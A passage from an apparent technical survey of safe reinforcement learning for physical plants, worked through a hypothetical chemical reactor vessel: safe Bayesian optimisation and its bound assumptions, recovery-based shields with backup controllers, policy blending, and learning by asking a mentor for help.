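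A "setting" can also be the parameters of a whole policy, and one trial then means running that policy for a while. However, the original SafeOpt needs a grid of candidate settings, and Fiedler and colleagues consider algorithms that need such a grid impractical beyond about three parameters. These algorithms are much better suited to tuning a few gains on an existing controller than to training a neural network from scratch.

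The loop protects f, the margin without noise. If the 1 °C of scatter comes from the feed rather than the sensor, the engineer must require a margin of several degrees instead of zero, as with the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues.

### Safe settings the agent never reaches

Suppose the vessel overheats at feed rates between 60% and 75% but runs safely above 75%, where the cold feed carries off enough heat. Suppose also that it makes the most product at 80%. The agent will widen its range to nearly 60% and stop. A trial at 60% reduces the spread at 75% only from 10 °C to about 9.5 °C, so predictions above 75% stay almost as uncertain as at the start. To learn more, the agent would have to try rates between 60% and 75%, which are unsafe.

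More data of the same kind doesn't help, so theorems about such algorithms guarantee the best policy only within a connected region. A policy belongs to this region if a continuous path of safe policies connects it to one known to be safe at the start. Reducing the required safety margin can join two separate regions. Letting the agent adjust more variables may also open a path. If it can raise the coolant flow along with the feed, for example, it may be able to go around the hot region.

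### Learning from repeated runs

The examples so far assume that a trial reveals the margin directly. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) instead use recorded runs to learn how the plant moves, how strong its disturbances are and how likely a given plan of actions is to be safe.

Their agent chooses among control plans described by a few parameters θ. Each plan has two probabilities. The safety level s(θ, t) is the probability that the plant is within its limits at time t, and the reset level r(θ, T) is the probability that a run ending at time T ends in a state from which a reset is possible. The agent may run a plan only if

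s(θ, t) ≥ 1 − ε at every time t up to T, and r(θ, T) ≥ 1 − ξ

The first condition is only a per-step guarantee, not one for the whole run.

To learn these probabilities, the agent runs the same plan Q times and estimates how the plant's states are distributed. It calculates how much of that distribution lies inside the limits and how much lies inside the reset region, then uses a kernel to extend both estimates to untried plans, much as a Gaussian process does. Of the plans whose lower confidence bounds meet both conditions, it runs the most uncertain one next. It stops exploring when no permitted plan is more uncertain than a chosen threshold η.

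Brogat-Motte and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every plan the agent runs meets both conditions. For sufficiently smooth dynamics, the number of plans N grows at most like 1/η³, provided Q is at least of the order of N³. Leaving out constants, ten plans would need 1,000 runs each, or 10,000 in total, which would take the vessel 27 years at one run a day.

The reset condition is even more demanding for a plant that nobody can restart. After each run, something must return the plant to a state newly drawn from the same starting distribution. On the vessel, an ordinary controller could do this by bringing the temperature and concentrations back to their usual values, provided the run ended in a state from which that is possible. According to the paper, operators can often reset a batch reactor only early on, before irreversible reactions occur. If ξ is 0.1, the probability that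 all seven runs of a week end in the reset region may be as low as 48%. To keep the risk that any of 10,000 runs is stranded below 1%, the engineer would need a ξ of about one in a million, and estimating a probability that finely takes more runs than the vessel will ever make. Because of fouling and wear, a run in year five also starts from a slightly different state than a run in year one.

In the simulated test, an object moved in a square with strong random disturbances around one point, and each run had to end within 2.5 units of the centre. The researchers used 1,000 rounds and set ε and ξ both to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, or removed the conditions. Stricter conditions left more plans unexplored, and exploration slowed or stopped at bottlenecks where the true probabilities were close to the threshold. Over 1,000 plans, the mean squared error of the predicted safety level was 0.70 at the strictest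 setting and 0.002 without conditions. An error of 0.70 is very large for a quantity between 0 and 1, but it probably comes from plans the agent never came near, for which the method predicts a safety level close to zero. Underestimating safety only makes the agent more cautious.

### Learning without going back to the start

The algorithms in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* learn during one continuous run. The next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus a bounded disturbance. A Gaussian process for each state variable gives a confidence band, and the agent keeps the set F of all dynamics that fit inside every band computed so far. It starts in a safe set in which a known controller can keep the plant, whichever dynamics in F are true.

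Each plan must keep the plant within its limits and return it to the safe set by the end under every dynamics in F. It must also take the plant through a state where the band is still wide under at least one dynamics in F. The agent cannot steer an unknown plant exactly to that state, but it learns something whether or not the plant follows the prediction. If it does, the agent collects a measurement where the band is wide. If the plant strays further than small model errors could explain, the model must have been poor somewhere along the route, and the agent now has data from there.

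Under the main theorem, the limits hold at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, however long the run lasts. Exploration also finishes after a finite number of plans, and by then the agent can certify every policy in the connected region that is safe with a margin. The guarantee can cover an unlimited run because the disturbance is bounded, so the only risk is that the confidence bands are wrong. A second algorithm, SageDynX, explores only as far as its task requires. It stops when the best reward under the most favourable dynamics in F is barely higher than the reward it can already guarantee.

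The drawback is that small errors can grow along a plan. If the vessel's reaction speeds up with heat, a temperature error might grow by 10% at each five-minute step. If each step also adds a new error of 0.1 °C, the total reaches 2.1 °C after an hour and 96 °C after four hours, so the agent can certify only short excursions from the safe set. The paper also proves a lower bound on the number of measurements that any algorithm with such a guarantee needs. For Matérn kernels with smoothness 3/2, a common family, halving the tolerated error multiplies this bound by about 10 with two state variables and about 400 with ten.

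SageDynX was tested in simulations of a drone with six state variables and a racing car with four, each repeated with 10 random seeds. The gap between its performance and that of an agent with perfect knowledge was about a tenth as large as the gap for the two comparison methods. One of these never learned, and the other explored for 500 or 1,000 steps before starting its task. Computing a sequence of actions for the car took 32 milliseconds on a laptop processor, so computing time would not be a problem for a vessel with five minutes between decisions.

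The theorem assumes that the dynamics never change, but a plant's dynamics change as it ages. Each new band removes possible dynamics from F, and none are ever added back. When deposits slow the vessel's cooling, its true behaviour can drift out of F, even if F once contained it. SafeOpt has the same weakness.

### Testing a policy on many possible plants

It is usually impossible to check a plan exactly against all the dynamics in F. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) replace this infinite set with M possible plants drawn at random from the prior. They clip each sample to the confidence band as data come in, and accept a policy only if it respects a slightly tightened limit on all of them. If M is large enough, at least one sample is close to the real plant with high probability, so a policy that meets the tightened limit on every sample is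 also safe on the real plant.

Exploration is also a constraint. The agent chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that pass the safety test and are expected to encounter enough uncertainty during a run. When no policy meets both conditions, the agent has learned enough and stops exploring. Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens after a finite number of episodes and that the final policy is close to the best in the connected region.

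The safety theorem holds with probability 1 − 2δ for all episodes together, but it limits only the expected cost of an episode, which can be low even if disasters occasionally happen. With two state variables and δ = 1%, the theorem requires at least about 250 samples for B = 2 and at least 300 billion for B = 5. The tightening of the limit grows with the square of the episode's length. For a one-day episode of 288 steps, a disturbance of 1 °C and a cost of 1 per violation, the tightening stays below one violation only if a sample matches the vessel to within 0.00001 °C everywhere. Vignola and colleagues call the required number of samples a conservative worst case and report that far fewer suffice in practice.

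With Gaussian processes, the method stayed within the cost limit in every episode over five seeds on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. A version that checked only the average prediction broke the limit in both tasks.

They also tested the method on a remote-controlled racing car, which had to drive around a pile of tyres while receiving 60 commands a second. Starting with data from recorded drives, the car improved its reward and stayed within its cost limit in three repetitions. For this test the researchers replaced the Gaussian processes with a group of neural networks, so the theorem does not cover their only experiment on a real machine. They add that their method in effect needs manual resets, which are hard to arrange in practice.

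### When the assumed numbers are wrong

Each of these three guarantees depends on a kernel and a value for B chosen in advance. As far as Fiedler and colleagues could establish, every implementation of SafeOpt and its descendants had replaced the proven multiplier with a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020) say in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* that this is because the proven bands are generally too wide to be useful.

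To see whether this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random curves with a norm of exactly 10 and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each. In the runs that used the proven multiplier, they set the maximum failure probability to 1%.

| Band | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, all curves | Unsafe runs, worst curve | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
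| B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

The 1% guarantee applies to each curve separately, so the average failure rate of 0.9% with B = 2.5 does not show that it holds. An engineer has one vessel, and if its behaviour resembles the worst curve, the true risk is 13 times the stated one. The correct bound prevented every failure, but nearly a third of the runs using it made no progress.

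A wrong length scale also breaks the guarantee. When the researchers assumed a length scale four times too long, 12.57% of runs were unsafe according to one figure in the paper, and 9.43% for the worst curve according to another. These values cannot both be right, but both are far above 1%.

The vessel shows why B is hard to choose. Suppose its margin is 12 °C at a feed rate of 50%, but the reaction runs away slightly above that and the margin at 51.5% is −1 °C. With B = 2, the agent judges 51.5% safe after its first trial and may well try it. Any curve this steep has a norm of at least 8.7. If the engineer had set B to 8.7, one reading of 12 °C would not have certified even the 50% setting, and a second identical reading would have extended the safe range by only about 0.6 percentage points either way. To choose well between 2 and 8.7, the engineer needs to know whether a runaway lies nearby,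 but the trials were meant to discover that.

Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Brogat-Motte and colleagues regard a known bound as a reasonable minimal assumption and suggest overestimating it when in doubt, which slows exploration. Fiedler and colleagues reply in effect that nobody can tell what a cautious overestimate would be, because no method turns realistic knowledge of a plant into a number for the norm. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude that algorithms relying on such a bound cannot at present ensure safety in practice. Their position is the stronger one for a plant that cannot be reset, because there is no warning before an accident if the bound is too low, and finding a good value by trial and error is itself unsafe.

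### Proposed repairs

Fiedler and colleagues' own remedy, LoSBO, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. The engineer supplies the steepest possible slope L of the curve and the largest possible measurement error E. After a reading y at x₁, a setting x counts as safe if

y − E − L · |x − x₁| ≥ 0

With a reading of 12 °C, E = 2 °C and L = 2.5 °C per percentage point, the safe range is 46% to 54%. The agent still uses the Gaussian process to choose which setting to try next, but if the Gaussian process is wrong, the agent only learns more slowly. If L and E are correct, the guarantee is certain rather than probabilistic. In the experiment above, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, failed to start in 0.02% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9%, better than SafeOpt with the correct B.

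Engineers can at least interpret a slope, and they may be able to derive one from the plant's physics or a detailed simulation. For the runaway vessel, a slope of 8.7 °C per point would still have left a range of about 1.2 points on either side. Noise can push the reading for a barely safe setting below the limit and set off an emergency stop, so Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling E to avoid false alarms. The larger objection is that the slope of an unknown function is about as hard to estimate as its norm, as Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*. LoSBO's good results also came from tests in which the researchers computed the slope from the true curve and added 10%.

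Tokmak and colleagues instead estimate B from the data, as *PACSBO* (2024) had done. After each trial, their algorithm generates 1,000 random curves that fit the readings so far, computes their norms and uses one of the largest as the estimate. More readings constrain the curves further, which tightens the estimate. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate fell below the true norm twice. The algorithm also tuned two parameters of a controller that balances a real pendulum on a rotating arm, and all 30 trials were safe.

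With the settings used in these experiments, the safety theorem guarantees a probability of 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, that all trials are safe, and there is a further 1% chance that the guarantee does not apply. The theorem also assumes that the true curve's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random curves. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption reintroduces prior knowledge. It could fail for a plant with a runaway reaction just beyond the tested range, because a random generator might rarely produce such a curve.

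Lew and colleagues replace the kernel with a neural network trained before deployment on data from many related systems, such as a robot carrying different payloads. The network supplies the basic shapes that are combined to model the unknown dynamics. During operation the robot adjusts only how much of each shape to use, which yields much tighter bands. It starts in a safe set and explores until it can certify a route to its goal. The guarantee gives a single probability that all limits hold over the whole run, however long that takes. The method ran on a real test platform for free-flying spacecraft. Its guarantee depends on two assumptions about the training, which engineers can check against data before they switch the system on. For the vessel, that would require records from sister vessels, or simulations varied widely enough to include a vessel that runs away at 51.5%.

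## Handing over to a backup controller while return is still possible

To prove that an action is safe without a backup controller, an engineer has to know what the agent will do afterwards. It is easier to prove that a simpler backup controller could still return the plant to a safe state after the action. The agent can then try almost any action that keeps this recovery possible.

This approach needs a trusted backup controller that can take over at any time. It also needs an invariant set, which is a set of states within the limits. Once the plant is in this set, it stays there as long as the backup controller is in charge. A shield uses this set to check each action the agent proposes, and hands control to the backup controller if the action fails.

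### The test before each action

The shield forecasts what happens if the agent takes its proposed action for one step and the backup controller runs the plant from then on. The current state is recoverable if the forecast reaches the invariant set within N steps without crossing a limit. The agent acts if the state is recoverable; otherwise the backup controller acts, and the shield repeats the test at the next step.

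Suppose the vessel's backup controller cuts the feed, cools at full power until the temperature is below 130 °C, and then holds it there. The invariant set contains the states below 130 °C with little unreacted material in the vessel. As before, the temperature can climb at most 1 °C a minute, and full cooling takes ten minutes to stop a climb. After that, the temperature falls 0.5 °C a minute. The engineer sets the limit for the test at 165 °C, which is 5 °C below the damage limit.

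At 149 °C, the agent proposes an action that could let the temperature climb at the full rate. The vessel would reach at most 154 °C after five minutes, peak at no more than 164 °C under the backup controller, and return to 130 °C within 83 minutes, or 17 steps. With N = 20, the shield accepts the action. At 152 °C it would reject the same action, because the peak could be 167 °C, but it would accept one that lets the temperature climb by at most 2 °C. A fixed operating limit of 150 °C would have ruled out both accepted actions.

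### Why the proof ignores the learned policy

The proof only has to show that the backup controller can still safely return the plant to the invariant set whenever the shield calls it. This is true at the start because the plant is already in that set. At any later step where the shield rejects an action, the previous action came from either the agent or the backup controller. If it came from the agent, the shield had already confirmed that the backup controller could safely return the plant from wherever that action led. If it came from the backup controller, that controller continues its return. In the example, an action that could add 5 °C passes the test only if the vessel is at or below 150 °C. The action takes the vessel to at most 155 °C, and from there the backup controller keeps it at or below 165 °C.

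This argument holds however the agent chooses its actions, even if its policy is an untrained neural network or a program written to crack the vessel. Engineers have to verify only the backup controller, which may be a single line of arithmetic.

With random disturbances, the forecast holds only with some probability, so the shield accepts an action if the return succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε_t. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, add up these tolerances with the union bound:

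P(no violation up to step T) ≥ 1 − (ε₀ + ε₁ + … + ε_T)

This is a whole-run guarantee. For 99.9% over the vessel's month, each step again gets a tolerance of about 1.2 in 10 million.

### A linear backup controller

The backup controller in this method is linear:

action = u_eq − K (x − x_eq)

Here x_eq is a state in which the plant can rest, u_eq is the action that keeps it there, and K sets how strongly the controller reacts to deviations. If the vessel rests at 120 °C with the coolant valve 40% open, and the controller opens the valve by 5 percentage points for every degree above that, the valve is 80% open at 128 °C. Goodall and Belardinelli compute K with the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method that balances deviations against control effort.

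A program called AROC then computes the invariant set. It calculates which states the controlled plant could reach from a set of starting states under any permitted disturbance, and encloses them in a simple convex shape. Repeating this yields a set the plant cannot leave. The enclosing shapes are slightly too large, so the program tends to certify a smaller set than the true one.

These calculations require a model of the plant. Goodall and Belardinelli treat the dynamics as unknown and have the agent learn them, but the controllers in their experiments came from linear approximations of the simulators' dynamics. The paper lists "privileged access" to the backup controller and its invariant set as an assumption. The agent learns how far outside that set it can go and still return.

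### Forecasting the return

Gaussian processes predict how each state variable changes in one step. The first forecast starts from the measured state, but every later one starts from an uncertain state, and the resulting distribution has no exact formula. The shield therefore approximates it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance. Because the backup controller is linear, the shield can do this calculation without random sampling.

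Each forecast step produces an ellipsoid that extends z standard deviations around the mean. The shield accepts the action if all the ellipsoids lie within the limits and the last one lies inside the invariant set. If the forecast peak is 158 °C with a standard deviation of 1.2 °C, the upper edge at the method's default z of 3.82 is 162.6 °C, and the action passes. With a standard deviation of 2 °C, the edge is 165.6 °C, and the backup controller takes over. The ellipsoids are wide where the model has little data, so the shield keeps the agent close to familiar states.

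A stricter tolerance only changes z, so it takes no extra computing time. A shield that samples possible futures would need about 46,000 samples per check for a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence, and about 40 million for the vessel's tolerance. In a pole-balancing task with N = 20, Goodall's check took 1.7 seconds, while drawing only 5,000 samples took 36 seconds.

The theorem for the learned model has weaker foundations than the one for the shield. It assumes that, with probability 1 − δ, the model's error never exceeds a certain multiple of its stated uncertainty. The shield uses the z of a normal distribution instead of computing that multiple. Fiedler and colleagues found a similar shortcut in SafeOpt implementations.

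The theorem also assumes that the forecasts are close to normally distributed. Goodall and Belardinelli checked this in two versions of an obstacle-avoidance task, and the forecasts failed a normality test at 13 of 21 time steps in one and 13 of 20 in the other. The deviations were small, but each test used 5,000 samples and so reveals little about the rare outcomes that matter here. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would occur 0.5 times on average in that many samples.

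The proof has another gap. It shows that each ellipsoid separately contains the plant with probability 1 − ε_t, but a safe return requires the plant to be inside all of them. With N = 20 and a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, the chance that the plant is outside at least one could be as high as 0.2%.

### Scores and violations

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. They compared it with methods including Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding (DMPS) and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). DMPS is an earlier shield, which was given the exact dynamics and ran without disturbances. CPO limits only the expected cost. The table gives the average reward for five of the tasks, followed by the probability of staying safe at the end of training.

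| Task | Goodall and Belardinelli's shield | DMPS | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 200, 100% | 200, 100% | 200, 100% |
| Balance the pole with a different reward | 31, 100% | 65, 100% | 152, 98% |
| Drive a weak car out of a valley | 91, 100% | 81, 100% | −30, 99.5% |
| Steer around an obstacle (second layout) | 23, 100% | 20, 100% | 15, 94% |
| One-legged hopping robot | 1,000, 100% | 1,000, 100% | 1,005, 98% |

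The shield was fully safe at the end of training in all ten tasks. In seven of them, counting ties, it also had the highest reward of the fully safe methods. The second row shows that safety can greatly reduce reward, since CPO's reward was five times as high with a 2% failure rate.

For the hopping robot, which has 11 state variables, the invariant set was so small that the shield rejected every action the agent proposed, and the robot earned its 1,000 points by standing still. The set was also an estimate, because Goodall and Belardinelli tested each candidate set with 256 simulated runs instead of computing the set with AROC. Even if all 256 runs succeed, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.2%.

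The theoretical bounds are lower than these scores. The results caption gives the tolerance as 1 in 100,000 per step, but most of the listed bounds, such as 98% over 200 steps, correspond to 1 in 10,000. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, the bound for the vessel's month would be about 14%.

### Unbounded noise and an untrained model

Goodall and Belardinelli's definition of the invariant set does not fit the assumed sensor noise. It requires the backup controller to keep the plant in the set for every possible sequence of disturbances and sensor errors. The disturbances have a maximum size, but the sensor errors are normally distributed, so they can be arbitrarily large. A large enough error would make the controller open the coolant valve when it should close it, or the reverse, and a long enough series of such errors would drive almost any plant out of its set.

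This matters little in practice if the sensors are good. With the published gains for the pole-balancing task, sensor noise typically changes the control signal by 0.8% of its maximum. An engineer can also repair the proof by computing the invariant set for errors of up to six standard deviations and adding the chance of a larger error to the allowance. For one sensor on the vessel, that chance is about 1 in 59,000 over a month.

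The period before the model is calibrated is a more serious problem. The algorithm starts with data from random actions. Goodall and Belardinelli report temporary safety violations early in training, while the model was still poorly calibrated. A model fitted to little data can be overconfident, and the shield then accepts actions that it should reject. The scores of 100% are from the end of training, but a violation on the vessel in the first week could be irreversible.

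The engineer could leave the backup controller in charge until the model's prediction errors match its stated uncertainty. But the vessel would then stay inside the invariant set, so the data would provide no evidence of the model's accuracy outside it. Any safety guarantee for the first excursions would still depend on assumptions about how quickly the vessel's behaviour can change, as with the Gaussian process methods in the previous section.

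### Falling back on a policy that already works

Many plants have a cautious controller that works well, although nobody has computed an invariant set for it. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use such a controller as the fallback. It can come from a simulator or from records of past operation. Their algorithm, SOOPER, gives each run a cost budget d and lets the agent act at step t only if

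cost so far + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d

Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the agent takes action a and the cautious policy then takes over. The estimate includes a penalty wherever the learned model is uncertain.

The agent trains mostly inside the learned model, where a simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can safely do better. A bonus for visiting uncertain states keeps it exploring. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, every run stays within the cost budget. They also prove that the agent's total shortfall in reward relative to the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of runs.

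The budget limits an expected discounted cost, which is a poor fit for permanent damage because later costs count for less. If a cracked vessel has a cost of 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the budget is 0.001, then a policy that is certain to crack the vessel at step 700, less than two and a half days into the run, satisfies the constraint, because 0.99⁷⁰⁰ is about 0.0009.

The proof also assumes that, from every state, the cautious policy's expected cost is no higher than the best policy's. This includes states the cautious policy would never reach on its own. A controller that has kept the vessel at 130 °C for ten years may never have had to bring it back from 155 °C, so its record may not show whether the assumption holds there.

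In a hardware test, a remote-controlled race car receiving 60 commands a second had to reach a goal behind three tyres. It started with a cautious policy from a simulator. Over five repetitions, it ended up earning about twice that policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout. The vessel requires high-probability limits on particular states and learning from a single run without resets, both of which Wendl and colleagues name as open problems.

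### Planning the return or learning it

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier method that computes a new return plan at every step instead of relying on a fixed backup controller. The agent proposes a probability distribution over actions. A "safety guide" then finds the closest distribution from which some sequence of later actions keeps the plant within its limits and ends in an invariant set, each with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This can allow more actions than a linear backup controller would, because any feasible plan is enough.

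They prove that the expected number of unsafe states in T training steps is at most εT. With ε at 1.2 in 10 million, this bound is 0.001 for the vessel's month, so the chance of any violation is at most 0.1%. In a simulation of a simplified four-rotor drone, they report perfect safety over a million training steps. They achieved this by shrinking the safe set slightly, which left room to recover from unsafe actions.

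The method assumes an exactly known linear plant with no disturbances, so the probabilities cover only the agent's random exploration. A penalty for corrections teaches the agent to propose safe actions, and Pfrommer and colleagues suggest removing the guide after training. Their proof of safety without the guide applies to the optimal policy, which training may not quite reach, so it is safer to leave the guide on when controlling a vessel.

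*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) learns both the test for handing over and the backup controller. It trains a "safety critic" to estimate the probability of a future violation, giving less weight to later violations. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, a learned recovery policy takes over and acts to reduce it. This policy only has to reach a nearby safe state, whereas the return policy of *Leave no Trace* has to go back to the start, which may take much longer.

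In six simulated tasks, the method's trade-off between successes and violations was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's. On a physical surgical research robot, which had to avoid obstacles using camera images, it was 3 times better. The method had fewer violations per success, but it has no guarantee when the dynamics are unknown. It also needs recorded examples of violations before it starts. These are easy to stage on a robot, but examples for a vessel's damage limit would have to come from other vessels that cracked.

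### Rules that depend on the past

Some safety rules concern a sequence of events. For example, an operator might require the feed to stay below 50% for half an hour after the vessel exceeds 148 °C. The current temperature does not show whether this rule is in force. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) handles such rules by adding a small automaton to the state. For the feed rule, the automaton would count the remaining five-minute steps. One of the paper's tests uses the video game Seaquest and requires a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, which takes an automaton with 31 states.

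The backup policy learns to minimise the probability of ever breaking the rule, and the shield estimates that probability for the case where the agent acts once and the backup policy then takes over. In Recovery RL, the critic instead estimates the risk of the mixture of both policies. A risky agent raises that estimate, so the recovery policy may step in when the backup could still have prevented a violation.

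If the transition probabilities are known, RecReg is safe from the first step. If they are not, the guarantee begins only after the agent has tried every action in every state a number of times of the order of

(H/ε)² · |S| · ln(|A||S|/δ)

where H is the number of steps within which danger must become apparent, ε now stands for the tolerated error in the forecast, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, 10 actions, a horizon of one hour, ε = 0.001 and δ = 1%, this is about 170 billion tries for each combination, leaving out constants. The combinations include shutting off the coolant at 160 °C.

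Goodall and Belardinelli also look at how to spend the risk allowance. For a run without an end date, they suggest the tolerances

ε_t = 6ε / (π² (t + 1)²)

which add up to ε. With a total allowance of 0.001, the first step gets 61% of it, and by the end of the vessel's first month a step gets about 8 in a trillion. A less wasteful method subtracts only the risk the agent actually takes at each step and carries the rest forward.

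In tests with known probabilities, RecReg earned more reward than ProbShield, an existing method with similar guarantees, on all four tasks. It met the required safety level on three. On the fourth it reached 95.1%, and the shortfall from the required 96% is within the measurement error.

### Better backups for larger systems

The hopping robot's shield was not useful because its backup controller could recover from so few states. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, train a better backup controller. Engineers certify only a small invariant set around a resting state, with a linear controller to hold the plant there. A neural network then learns to steer the plant into this set quickly without crossing a limit. Nobody has to verify the network, because the method simulates the plant's whole return before each decision and relies on the network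 only in states from which the plant arrives safely.

The test used a simulated drone with ten state variables, which had to follow a vertical loop that passed above a permitted ceiling. The learned backup could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for a hand-designed one. It therefore let the main policy fly closer to the ceiling, and the average position error fell from 1.34 to 0.59 metres. All 10,000 test flights were safe with either backup, while none of the same policy's flights were safe without the safety layer.

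These guarantees are absolute, but they apply to a plant with exactly known dynamics and no random disturbances. Yun and colleagues show that shields can handle larger systems, but do not address what happens when the forecast is wrong.

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) presents another method, which works with any trained policy that comes with an estimate of its own future reward. At each step, the method uses that estimate and some randomness to choose between the trained policy and a fallback controller. If the fallback is certain to bring the plant to a target region and keep it there, the combination is too. The method needs no model of the plant. However, Malaniya and colleagues state that it neither detects nor prevents violations of limits, so a vessel could pass through 172 °C before reaching its target temperature.

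### The price of switching early

A shield that overrides the agent too often slows learning as well as production. When it replaces an action, the agent sees the result of the backup's action and learns little about its own. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this on a simulated cart with a pole in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*. The backup controller steered the cart to the centre, while the agent had to hold it 10 or 20 centimetres to one side. With abrupt switching, the share of replaced actions fell at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps, and learning stagnated.

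Their method, AutoSafe, blends the two actions:

action = (1 − λ) · agent's action + λ · backup's action

The weight λ on the backup's action is 0 well inside the safe set and rises to 1 at its boundary. If the agent chooses a coolant valve opening of 40%, the backup chooses 100% and λ is 0.25, the valve opens to 55%. Blending also shrinks the agent's random exploration, by a quarter in this example and by more as the plant gets closer to the boundary.

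AutoSafe had no violations in any of four simulated tasks. A conventional switch between the same kinds of controllers had none in two of them but averaged 50 violations with a drone, where it also earned far less reward (17.5 versus 741). The conventional switch scored slightly better at regulating a patient's blood glucose. AutoSafe also trained a controller on a real cart and pole over three runs, with 50 decisions a second.

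A blend of two safe actions can be unsafe. If a vehicle can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, averaging the two steering actions sends it straight into the obstacle. AutoSafe therefore keeps a hard switch at the boundary, and its safety depends on the backup controller. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate or overly cautious model of the plant limits how much the agent can explore and achieve.

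### When there is nothing safe to fall back on

Shields are easiest to build when stopping is safe. In six of the ten tasks on which Goodall and Belardinelli tested their Gaussian process shield, the backup controller brakes a moving object to a standstill. Many plants have no such safe resting state. Cutting the vessel's feed does not remove the material already inside, which keeps reacting and needs cooling for hours. Switching off a data centre's chillers causes the overheating that the controller is supposed to prevent, and a fusion plasma needs a controlled ramp-down. Wendl and colleagues criticise an earlier method for assuming an emergency stop that can in effect "stop time" in any state. A fixed rule such as "cool at full power" can fail too. If the controller follows it without cutting the feed, the cold vessel fills with unreacted material that may heat up violently later.

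A backup controller can also fail when the shield calls it. The vessel's backup uses the same coolant valve and temperature sensor as the agent, so a stuck valve disables both. Suppose the valve sticks once in 1,000 emergency openings and the shield calls the backup ten times a month. The risk from the valve alone is then about 1% a month, ten times the total allowance of 0.1%. The theorem that adds up the tolerances omits this risk because it assumes the backup works as designed. An agent that repeatedly triggers the shield raises the risk with every extra call, even if the test classifies each action correctly.

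Ageing has a similar effect, because a fouled vessel can overshoot further than the original test assumed. If the model keeps learning, its forecasts may adjust to the change, but the invariant set comes from an earlier calculation that somebody has to repeat as the plant wears.

None of the methods with proofs removes the need for a fallback. Yun and colleagues learn most of the return to safety but still need a small certified set at the end of it. RecReg learns its backup policy, but has to try fatal actions first if the probabilities are unknown. Goodall and Belardinelli propose, as future work, computing the backup controller for their Gaussian process shield during operation. If there is no state from which an available controller can keep the plant within its limits, the invariant set is empty and there is no basis for the shield to accept even the first action. The engineer then has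 to change the plant, for example by adding a separate emergency cooling supply, before any agent can learn on it with this kind of guarantee.

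## Asking a person before trying something unfamiliar

An operator who has run the vessel for ten years may know what to do in a state from which nobody has computed a safe return. An agent that can ask this operator does not have to learn by trial which actions crack the wall. But questions take the operator's time, so the agent should need fewer of them as it learns. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) work out when an agent can ask less often over time and remain almost as safe as the person it asks.

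### Multiplying the chances of survival

At each step t, the agent sees the state x_t. It either chooses an action y_t itself or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do in that state. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, given that none has happened before. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm. The chance of getting through all T steps is therefore the product

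μ₁(x₁, y₁) · μ₂(x₂, y₂) · … · μ_T(x_T, y_T)

The agent's regret is the mentor's product of payoffs minus the agent's, for the same sequence of states. If the mentor would have a 99.95% chance of keeping the vessel intact for a month and the agent has a 99.85% chance, the regret is 0.001. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes the payoffs, because it cannot tell from an intact vessel whether the last action carried a risk of one in a million or one in ten.

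Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to go to zero as T grows, and the number of questions to grow more slowly than T. Learning theorists usually require only that the average regret per step go to zero, which allows any number of disasters as long as they become rarer. Total regret cannot shrink during a run, but an agent set up for a longer run takes less risk in total because it asks more questions.

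### Why a few questions are not enough in general

If the mentor's policy can be anything, avoiding catastrophe conflicts with asking few questions. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions an agent asks grows more slowly than the number of time steps T, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1. Such an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some environment where the mentor is perfectly safe, even if the agent knows all the states in advance.

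The proof uses one measured quantity, which takes a random value between 0 and 1 at each step, and divides this range into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions has no risk. A separate coin toss decides which, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. The other action's risk rises from zero at the edges of the section to L/(2f) in the middle. L is the fastest rate at which the risk can change with the measured quantity.

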